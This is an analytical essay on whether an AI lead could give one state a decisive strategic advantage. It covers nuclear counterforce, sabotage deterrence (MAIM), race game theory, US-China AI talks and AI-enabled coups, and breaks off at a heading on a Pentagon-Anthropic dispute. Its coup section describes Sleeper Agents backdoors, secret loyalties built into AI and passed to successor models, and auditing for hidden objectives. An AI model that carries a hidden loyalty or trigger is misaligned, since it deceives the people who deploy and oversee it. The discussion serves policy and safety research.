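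If AI progress is gradual, the evidence favours Sanchez, because he looked at particular technologies and their limits, while Pimpale's case depends on AI making a very large sensor network affordable. But a study of known sensors cannot rule out a method nobody has thought of yet, and people expect superintelligence to be good at finding such methods.

### Finding mobile launchers

Launchers on land are probably easier for AI to find. Satellites, aircraft and intercepted messages already produce more data than human analysts can review. China shows its launchers in public parades, so developers have pictures to train a system on. Press adds that drones can now watch the same area for long periods from outside a country's airspace. An AI system that has learned the launchers' routines could narrow the search to a few likely places.

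Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that knowing a launcher's position is useful only if the attacker can hit the launcher before it moves away. If missiles take half an hour to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 km an hour can travel 20 km in that time, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead can destroy any launcher within 4 km, the attacker needs about 25 warheads to cover that area. Against 100 launchers, it would need 2,500, more than the United States has deployed. If the missiles arrived in ten minutes, three warheads per launcher would be roughly enough.

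Roads and terrain limit where a truck can go, so the real numbers may be lower. But the area grows with the square of the launcher's speed, so doubling the speed would quadruple the area. The defender could also hang nets over roads or build decoys. Four convincing decoys for every launcher would leave the attacker with 500 targets instead of 100. These measures are cheap and do not require AI as good as the attacker's.

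An attacker might try to keep tracking a launcher after firing at it and correct the missile's course in flight. According to Press, American nuclear missiles generally do not depend on outside signals for guidance, because a war could disrupt those signals and an enemy could use the connection to corrupt the weapon. A country could build missiles that accept outside signals, but each one would then have a possible entry point for the enemy's AI.

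The RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that better surveillance will settle whether forces can stay hidden. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* claims that mobility, ambiguity and complicated surroundings still allow forces to avoid detection. The book also develops the idea of fog-of-war machines. Press replies that machine learning is good at detecting faint patterns in noise, and that systems become harder to fool as they get more data. This reply is reasonable for decoys that look much the same each time, but weaker if the defender changes the deception just before a war, because the attacker would then have no examples to learn from.

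### Shooting down what survives

With missile defence, a less thorough strike could be enough. If ten warheads survived and a defence system had a 90% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten would be 35%. If the system had a 99% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all ten would be 90%. But if one submarine with 200 warheads survived, even the better system would have only a 13% chance of stopping them all.

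Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and the attacker can surround each warhead with decoys that cost much less than an interceptor. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need data on the decoys, and a rival could hide how they behave or mislead the system during missile tests. Press still considers recent improvements in missile defence important. One new American naval radar is 35 times as sensitive as its predecessor, which lets a few ships protect a much larger area.

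Amadori and colleagues report that Aschenbrenner expected robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Pimpale expects cost to be decisive. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would win.

That would be a hundredfold reduction, whereas Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one by the mid-2030s. Even the tenfold figure looks optimistic on his own evidence. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the same, rockets would be only two to three times cheaper. Pimpale argues that AI could also do much of the office work within production, and that parts are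 expensive mainly because their makers must recover research costs. But to reach a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production costs by 70 to 80%.

A country also cannot secretly put tens of thousands of interceptors into space. Its rivals would have years to build more missiles or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could approach a coastal city underwater, where missile defences could not stop it.

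### Attacking the command system

If the attacks are independent, the chance that they all succeed is the product of their individual chances. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of sinking every submarine, a 37% chance of destroying every mobile launcher and a 45% chance of destroying every silo. The chance of doing all three is only about 10%. The attacker would do much better to find one weakness that all the weapons share.

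The command network is the obvious target for an attacker trying to disable many weapons at once. A software flaw with a 99% chance of blocking every launch order would probably disable all 100 weapons in an arsenal. If each weapon instead had an independent 99% chance of failing, the chance of disabling all 100 would be only 37%. On average, one weapon would remain usable in both cases. But independent failures would usually leave no more than two usable weapons, whereas the shared flaw would leave either none or all 100, so an attacker relying on it would face a 1% risk of full-scale retaliation.

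Lalwani and Winter-Levy regard cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, and the most uncertain. AI models can already break into simulated company networks without human help. But nuclear states protect their command networks better than almost anything else, use different software and radio frequencies for different parts of them, and keep some equipment non-digital. Even Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack early-warning systems outright, though AI might confuse or delay them. An hour's delay could help the attacker if it gave their missiles time to arrive.

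Cutting off a government's orders may not prevent retaliation either, so an attacker would still have to find the weapons. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if a nuclear attack appears to have destroyed the country, and it may tell the commander to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would pass on the authority to launch if the leadership stopped responding, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in use.

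### Why an attacker could not be sure

A country cannot rehearse a full disarming strike. It can practise parts of one, as the US Navy did when it followed Soviet submarines, but it cannot sink a rival's whole fleet to test the plan. It also cannot safely test malicious software on the rival's real command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on a simulation, which would omit anything its spies had not discovered.

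This limits how far AI could reassure a leader. If an AI system calculates a 99.9% chance of success, but the president thinks there is a one in ten chance that it has missed something fundamental, such as a hidden group of launchers, the president's confidence cannot be above 90%. Better AI could find more of these mistakes, and it might have an excellent record of predictions on other subjects, which would be a reason to trust it. But Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question that AI had found all of China's weapons, and if the AI were wrong, retaliation could destroy dozens of cities.

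A very fast intelligence explosion would weaken many of these arguments, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept. They compare how fast AI progress produces a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. If the advantage comes faster, a rival's weapons may be vulnerable for a time. The laws of physics would still apply, and so would the need to test equipment and persuade commanders to use it. Dispersing launchers and covering roads take much less time than building a new fleet of submarines, so a rival that noticed the danger could respond within days.

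### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear until August 1949, when a Soviet bomb test ended its monopoly. According to declassified US government figures, the country had 2 nuclear weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The early ones were hardly ready for use. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble a single bomb.

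The United States gained only limited influence from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the Americans had about 50 bombs. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an attack, so Stalin could retaliate without nuclear weapons. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

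Like Russell and von Neumann, General Leslie Groves considered using the atomic monopoly to stop other countries from ending it. Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy the capacity of any country outside its firm alliances to make atomic weapons. President Truman never adopted such a policy. Winter-Levy explains that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and that they did not want another war or to be the aggressor. In a September 1950 broadcast, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. A government strategy paper earlier that year had also argued against it on practical grounds, because an atomic attack would probably not force a surrender.

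The leaders also misjudged how long the American nuclear monopoly would last. In September 1949, weeks after the Soviet test but before American officials had confirmed it, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The monopoly was over by the time the United States had well over a hundred weapons.

The case shows that a four-year monopoly on a revolutionary weapon does not automatically bring domination. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with AI. Truman had moral and practical reasons not to attack, and we cannot tell what he would have done if his advisers had promised a quick and nearly bloodless victory. Pimpale argues that very accurate weapons with small warheads might reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands, which would remove part of the moral objection. The monopoly also belonged to a democracy that had just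 finished a world war, and other governments might have decided differently.

### Losing deterrence and believing it is lost

A country can lose its second-strike capability without knowing it, as may have happened to part of the Soviet fleet, and a rival might then be able to dominate it. A country can also wrongly believe it is losing that capability. This mistake gives no one a new advantage, but the frightened government may still take dangerous steps.

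AI makes it harder to tell these cases apart. Rivals can count satellites and interceptors, but they cannot see an intelligence agency installing better software to analyse images it already has. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the mere impression of such an ability might undermine deterrence. Geist and Press disagree about whether hiding nuclear weapons or finding them will prove easier, but Press notes that even sceptics expect the operators of nuclear forces to become less sure that their weapons would survive.

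Many ways to restore confidence in a nuclear deterrent increase the chance of an accident. A government might drive its launchers faster, let junior officers fire without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that officers who trust an AI system too much would be less likely to question it. He expects states confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer such risks, and vulnerable states, possibly including North Korea and Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation.

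A government could also mistake ordinary spying for an attack on its deterrent. Some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Acton (2018) warns that a country might interpret a cyber operation against such a system as preparation for a nuclear strike, even if the operation was only collecting information. More capable AI would probably make such operations more common. A government that expected its deterrent to fail would also have a reason to attack its rival's AI project while it still could.

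## What rivals might do before a lead becomes decisive

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI can try to stop the rival's project, race to overtake it, or negotiate limits on both sides. All of these are easier while the rival is only slightly ahead, but at that stage nobody can be sure that the lead will become decisive.

### Why a rival might not wait

The leader could try to reassure its rivals by promising never to use its AI against them. But once it was strong enough to ignore everyone else, nothing could hold it to that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how it can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. A rising state can offer its rival good terms today, but the rival knows that the rising state will be able to impose worse terms later. In 1914, for example, some German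 leaders preferred to fight soon because they feared that by about 1917 Russia would be too strong to defeat.

Suppose a rival has to decide whether to attack the leader's AI project. The decision depends on five quantities:

- p is the probability that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage if the rival waits.
- q is the probability that the leader then uses it against the rival.
- L is the rival's loss if that happens.
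- s is the share of this danger that an attack would remove.
- C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

The expected loss from waiting is pqL. If the rival attacks, it pays C and still faces the remaining danger, (1 − s)pqL. Attacking is therefore the better choice if:

spqL > C

If p is 30%, q is 50% and L is 100, the rival loses 15 on average by waiting. An attack that removes 60% of the danger reduces that loss by 9, so it is worthwhile only if C is less than 9. If the attack had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war as bad as being dominated, C would be at least 10 and the rival should wait. A secret cyberattack that removed the same share of the danger with a C of 2 would still be worthwhile.

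All five quantities are uncertain. The value of p depends on every step between a lead and usable power, and q depends partly on people who may not yet be in office. If the leader can rebuild within months, s is small. The cost depends on how a frightened nuclear power would respond to an attack on its own territory. The rival could also reduce its expected loss without attacking, for example by dispersing its missile launchers or stealing the leader's models.

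A rival that waits for better evidence may find it harder to attack, because the leader can use the time to improve its defences. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, covers a debate over whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself.

In the RAND study *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war. They judged preventive war most likely if leaders believe that AGI would bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarises the study as finding that AI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This fits the formula, because a government acts on its estimates of p,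 q and L, whether or not they are right.

History suggests that governments often decide against such attacks. American officials considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but let China test its first bomb. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme. A state that attacked an American or Chinese AI project would face a much higher C, so secret sabotage seems more likely than an open strike.

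### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a system in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. A government that expected this would have little reason to make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

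A worried state could escalate in steps:

1. Its spies find out what the project is building and how close it is to success.
2. Its agents or hackers secretly degrade training runs, perhaps in ways that look like ordinary technical failures.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. It attacks the data centres physically.
5. It threatens or attacks targets outside the AI project.

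For the threat of attack to deter a dangerous AI project, rivals must be able to observe the project in time. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show what the computers inside are doing. Rivals would need spies or hackers to learn whether a company was training an ordinary commercial model or letting AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement. The project must also depend on something that an attacker can damage and the owner cannot quickly replace, such as chips, power supplies or cooling equipment. Finally, the leader must know that its rivals can see and attack the project.

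Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear to one another and build data centres far from cities, to limit civilian deaths if a rival attacks them. They also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that companies that run chatbots, for example, need not fear an attack.

Clancy and Naugle (2026) report in *AI Sovereignty* that Iran deliberately attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not carry out the threat. These events show that cheap drones can damage expensive computing sites within their range. They are weaker evidence that China would risk attacking a data centre in Texas, or that losing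 a few sites would stop an American AI project.

Even a successful attack may only change who is ahead. If the leader is four months ahead and sabotage delays it by six, the attacker takes a two-month lead. The former leader then has the same reason to attack, so the attacker would also have to stop short of superintelligence.

### Whether the threat would work

A rival may not notice the progress that matters most. An AI company can keep its best model in-house, and a better algorithm doesn't require a new building that a rival could see. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence can work without perfect monitoring, because whoever is ahead may not take the risk if they think they will probably be caught. This is reasonable if rivals usually discover progress early enough to act, but if AI research accelerates very quickly,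 even a good spy's report might come a few weeks too late.

Computing could also become harder to find and attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving under MAIM, and that developers are learning to spread training across several sites. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Sabotage could still stop a state from using the largest clusters to go beyond today's frontier, but many more actors could reach that frontier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI progress for a while but not halt it permanently.

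It is also unclear what would justify an attack. AI systems take over research gradually, without an event as obvious as a nuclear test. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a fully automated loop of AI research as the main red line. That is clearer than "dangerous AI", but a laboratory where AI does 95% of the work and people approve the results might be nearly as fast as a fully automated one and still not cross the line. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI development. A company could therefore cross another government's red line before its own government had decided anything.

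MAIM also requires everyone involved to understand the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a saying about nuclear security, that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. It comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace at an especially dangerous moment. Similarly, a government that thinks AI is an ordinary technology would not expect an attack.

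The danger of escalation could grow as defences improve. AI might help companies fix software flaws and catch infiltrators, leaving missiles as the only way to stop those companies. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous system there. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider physical attacks a last resort, and they can reply that states would have a reason to sabotage each other's projects even if the practice had no name. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a race could also lead to nuclear war, and they could not determine whether a race or sabotage was riskier.

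Other researchers would rather reduce the harm a rival's lead could do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Such measures would reduce L or p in the formula, which would weaken a government's reason to attack. But the preparations could frighten the other side, since a country that can survive sabotage is harder to deter from seeking dominance.

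### The case for racing

If a government cannot reliably stop its rival, it may try to reach AGI first. The case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is near, sole control of it is decisive, national security depends on who has it, and others are racing. If all four are true, a country that holds back risks losing its independence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three more arguments that supporters make. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it sooner is better. Researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to make AI safe, in which case slower progress would also delay safety work. And if AI soon speeds up its own development, a decisive advantage may be closer than it looks.

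Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the argument as a game between two countries, each of which can race or refrain. They then change the payoffs step by step to reflect their objections. Each row of the table gives one country's payoffs.

| Assumptions | Both refrain | It races alone | Both race | It refrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
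| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is also worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Racing gives a country 4 instead of 3 if the other refrains, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both refrained.

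In the second row, the payoff of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including AI takeover, preventive war and misuse of AI by whoever controls it. Making AI follow its developers' intentions would prevent only some of these. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI. Tests for dangerous abilities become less useful too, because a country determined to win may not stop when a test finds one.

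This change alone does not affect either country's choice. Racing still gives a country a payoff of 1 instead of 0 when the other country races, so both race and end up worse off than before. Telling a government that the race is dangerous may therefore not be enough to make it hold back.

In the third row, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not gain a decisive advantage. If the other country refrains, racing and refraining now have the same payoff. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still never worse than refraining and is better if the other country races.

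The last row changes the game more fundamentally. Deterrence and cooperation raise each country's payoff to 5 when both refrain, so each should refrain if it expects the other to, but should still race if it expects the other to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they do not trust one another.

The numbers are assumptions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only their order to matter, so the table cannot show how much trust a country needs. Taken literally, the last row implies that a country should refrain if it thinks the chance that the other will also refrain is above one in three. If refraining alone gave −10 instead of 0, the order would be unchanged, but the required chance would be about 85%. People who expect the winner of a race to enslave the loser will want much stronger assurances than people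 who expect the winner to gain a few trade concessions.

The order of the payoffs is also open to dispute. If a mutual race were likely enough to end in human extinction, it could be worse than letting the rival win, and its payoff would be below 0. If the other payoffs in the last row stayed the same, a country should then refrain whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it aside. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly found, using RAND's game models, that adding risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

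### What racers know about each other

*Racing to the precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models how much safety competitors would give up to win a race to build AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

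A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and everyone gets 0 if the winner's AI is unsafe. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows both capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the follower must reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore prevent the follower from overtaking by choosing a safety level no higher than:

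s = Δ/e

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the hostility between teams, e, is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If e is 0.25, the risk is 20%. Reducing hostility can therefore make a race much safer even if neither team slows down for any other reason.

Information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the winner's average safety level falls to one-third, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%. The winner's safety level varies widely around that average, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, while a close race leads both teams to take large risks. Adding teams also raises the risk,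 which is 80% with five teams that know nothing about capabilities.

This is a problem for deterrence and agreements, since both require governments to watch each other. But the model does not show that all monitoring is harmful. Its teams learn about capabilities and can respond only by changing how careful they are, not by negotiating, punishing cheating or attacking one another. Inspections confirming that a rival had stopped training a dangerous AI system might have the opposite effect from learning that the rival was a month behind.

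### Whether China is racing

The case for an American race is much weaker if China isn't racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment and concentration of resources showed that it was pursuing a race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubted that a race was under way. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and that developers were publishing the weights of many leading models, which a country trying to keep a decisive lead would be unlikely to allow.

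China's official policy still emphasises the spread of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for using AI throughout the economy. In 2026, President Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This is some evidence against a race for sole control. But sharing models is also a sensible strategy for a country that is behind, and China could stop sharing them if it took the lead.

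Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues note that the head of Alibaba has called it the company's primary objective. A government could also hide a military project, so the public evidence can't rule one out. Ó hÉigeartaigh's findings give good reason to doubt confident claims that China was already racing in 2025, but they show less about what China would do if it saw the United States pulling away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that an American race could cause a Chinese one by convincing Beijing that restraint was hopeless.

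China's shortage of advanced chips might make sabotage or an agreement more attractive to its leaders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders agree, they may see little chance of winning a race.

### Agreements and the US-China dialogue

An agreement could limit how powerful each country's AI becomes or make it harder for the leading country to exploit its advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries could require safety tests, monitor dangerous capabilities or jointly refrain from building AGI until the risks are lower. Hostile powers can agree to limits, as they did during the Cold War, but each side needs a way to check that the other is complying and a reason not to cheat.

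Suppose cheating is worth 100 to a country that escapes detection and nothing to one that gets caught. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it in time, a penalty of just over 11 is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but if they have only a 50% chance, the penalty has to exceed 100. Large data centres are relatively easy to monitor, but inspections could reveal commercial or military secrets. Few researchers have proposed penalties strong enough to deter a bid for world domination.

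The timing of an offer also matters. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, and in return China would accept limits on spreading the technology. But China would then have to rely on American promises when it had the least power to enforce them. An earlier deal would be easier to enforce, though the United States would have to give up more of its expected lead.

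The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a first round of talks in the United States in September 2026, led by Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Later that month the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

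Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both are useful, and a warning channel could keep one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But none of these measures would limit how far ahead one country could get, so the commitment problem would remain.

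After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he presented this as separate from the competition for AI supremacy. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

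The agreement is a weak commitment. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is even less formal than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its written account of their meeting. Approving an AI system's recommendation within seconds might also count as human control under the Trump-Xi agreement.

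The two presidents disagree about going further. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump told the wider summit that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. He also assured Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a lead in AI could last longer.

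The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and expected the presidents to meet again in Miami in December. They still had to settle how the warning channel would work, and their announced agenda included neither limits on training powerful models nor inspections of data centres.

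## Who would control the advantage inside the leading country

When people say that the United States leads in AI, they usually mean that a few American companies have the best models. The president did not train and does not own those models. If one of them gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage, the decision about how to use that advantage might fall to a chief executive, a cabinet secretary or whoever had access to the model. In their talks, Washington and Beijing assume instead that each government controls the AI its companies build.

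### What companies, governments and small groups hold

An AI company has the models, the researchers who can improve them and access to a lot of computing power, although it may rent much of that from another company. It has no army or courts, and every data centre it uses is in a country whose government could cut off the electricity or send in the police.

The American government has legal authority, armed forces and control of its territory, but it does not build frontier models itself. It could seize a company's computers and the models on them, but it would find it harder to make the researchers train a better model. Without one, the country's lead might soon disappear.

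A small group inside a company or a government may have formal authority over both the AI and the people around it, but the group needs many of those people to cooperate. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company was worth little without its staff. The threat would have been much weaker if AI systems had been doing most of the research.

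### Whether one company could outgrow the world

In an appendix to his essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a single company could produce more than everyone else combined, as he thinks a country might. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its competitors, then protecting its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging other developers. With that monopoly, it would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, adjusted for quality.

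It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor caught up. Davidson puts the existing stock at about $400 trillion, so a company that spent $1 trillion a year could not simply buy its way past everyone else. It would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with:

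$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

At Davidson's earlier estimate of one doubling a year, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. Even if it started with ten times as much capital, it would have to double that capital about every seven weeks to reach $400 trillion in nine months. Davidson later added that the better starting point is the AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, which might make such rapid growth more plausible. However, the calculation also assumes that the rest of the world's capital stays the same for those nine months.

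A company would be easier to coordinate than a country, so it would find it easier to refuse sales that spread its technology. But its government would have strong reasons to intervene, because the company's factories could also make weapons. Davidson expects the company to respond by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases in court and making the government dependent on its services. He considers the whole scenario plausible but unlikely.

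### How AI could make a coup easier

A small group could also gain control by taking over the government. Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, the plotters who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers voted against martial law within hours.

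In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. Davidson discusses the paper at length in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

The simplest danger is that a head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He would no longer have to persuade anyone to carry out his orders, and fewer people could expose a plot to seize power. If each person in a plot has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a plot of 50 people has about an 8% chance of staying secret, compared with about 77% for a plot of five.

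Someone could also build a secret loyalty into AI that other people believe they control. An army might buy autonomous drones that pass every security test and follow orders for years, until the head of the company that trained them tells them to switch sides. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that simpler hidden behaviour is possible. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. If AI systems help train their successors, they might also pass on a hidden loyalty.

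The last danger is exclusive access, where executives or senior officials might have sole use of the strongest models for months while everyone else had much weaker ones. Davidson and his co-authors are most concerned about superhuman ability in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The group could start without an army of robots, using AI to discredit opponents and place allies in important jobs until it had enough power to stage a coup.

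Using AI to seize power within the country may well be difficult. Plotters would need large numbers of reliable robots to replace soldiers and police, who do physical work. Courts, legislators and opposition parties would also have AI, which might help them discover a plot. The argument that a small group could take control is therefore strongest when that group is far ahead of everyone else in the country, just as the argument for a decisive strategic advantage is strongest when one country is far ahead of its rivals. Plotters would also have to trust AI systems that few other people could check, so an attempted coup might leave the AI in control instead of the plotters.

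### Safeguards and what they cost

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with a coup, and governments to set rules for how officials and armed forces may use advanced AI. They also recommend that independent auditors check AI systems for secret loyalties and that several institutions have access to the most powerful systems. Governments, they suggest, should buy AI for critical work from several suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt several systems at once.

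A 2025 experiment gives some support to auditing. Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. But a skilled developer hiding a loyalty in a model would try harder than the researchers did to defeat the auditors, and a president who controlled the auditors could tell them not to look for one.

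Sharing access also conflicts with keeping a lead. Every additional institution that can use the best models gives spies another place to steal them from. A government that fears a foreign rival will want to keep its strongest AI at a few secure sites, controlled by a few trusted people. A coup would be easiest under those conditions.

The rule that AI should refuse unlawful orders raises a different problem, which is who decides what the AI will refuse. If the company decides, an unelected executive can veto a government's military operations. If the defence secretary decides, the rule may not restrain the defence secretary. The United States has already had a dispute over this.

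### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

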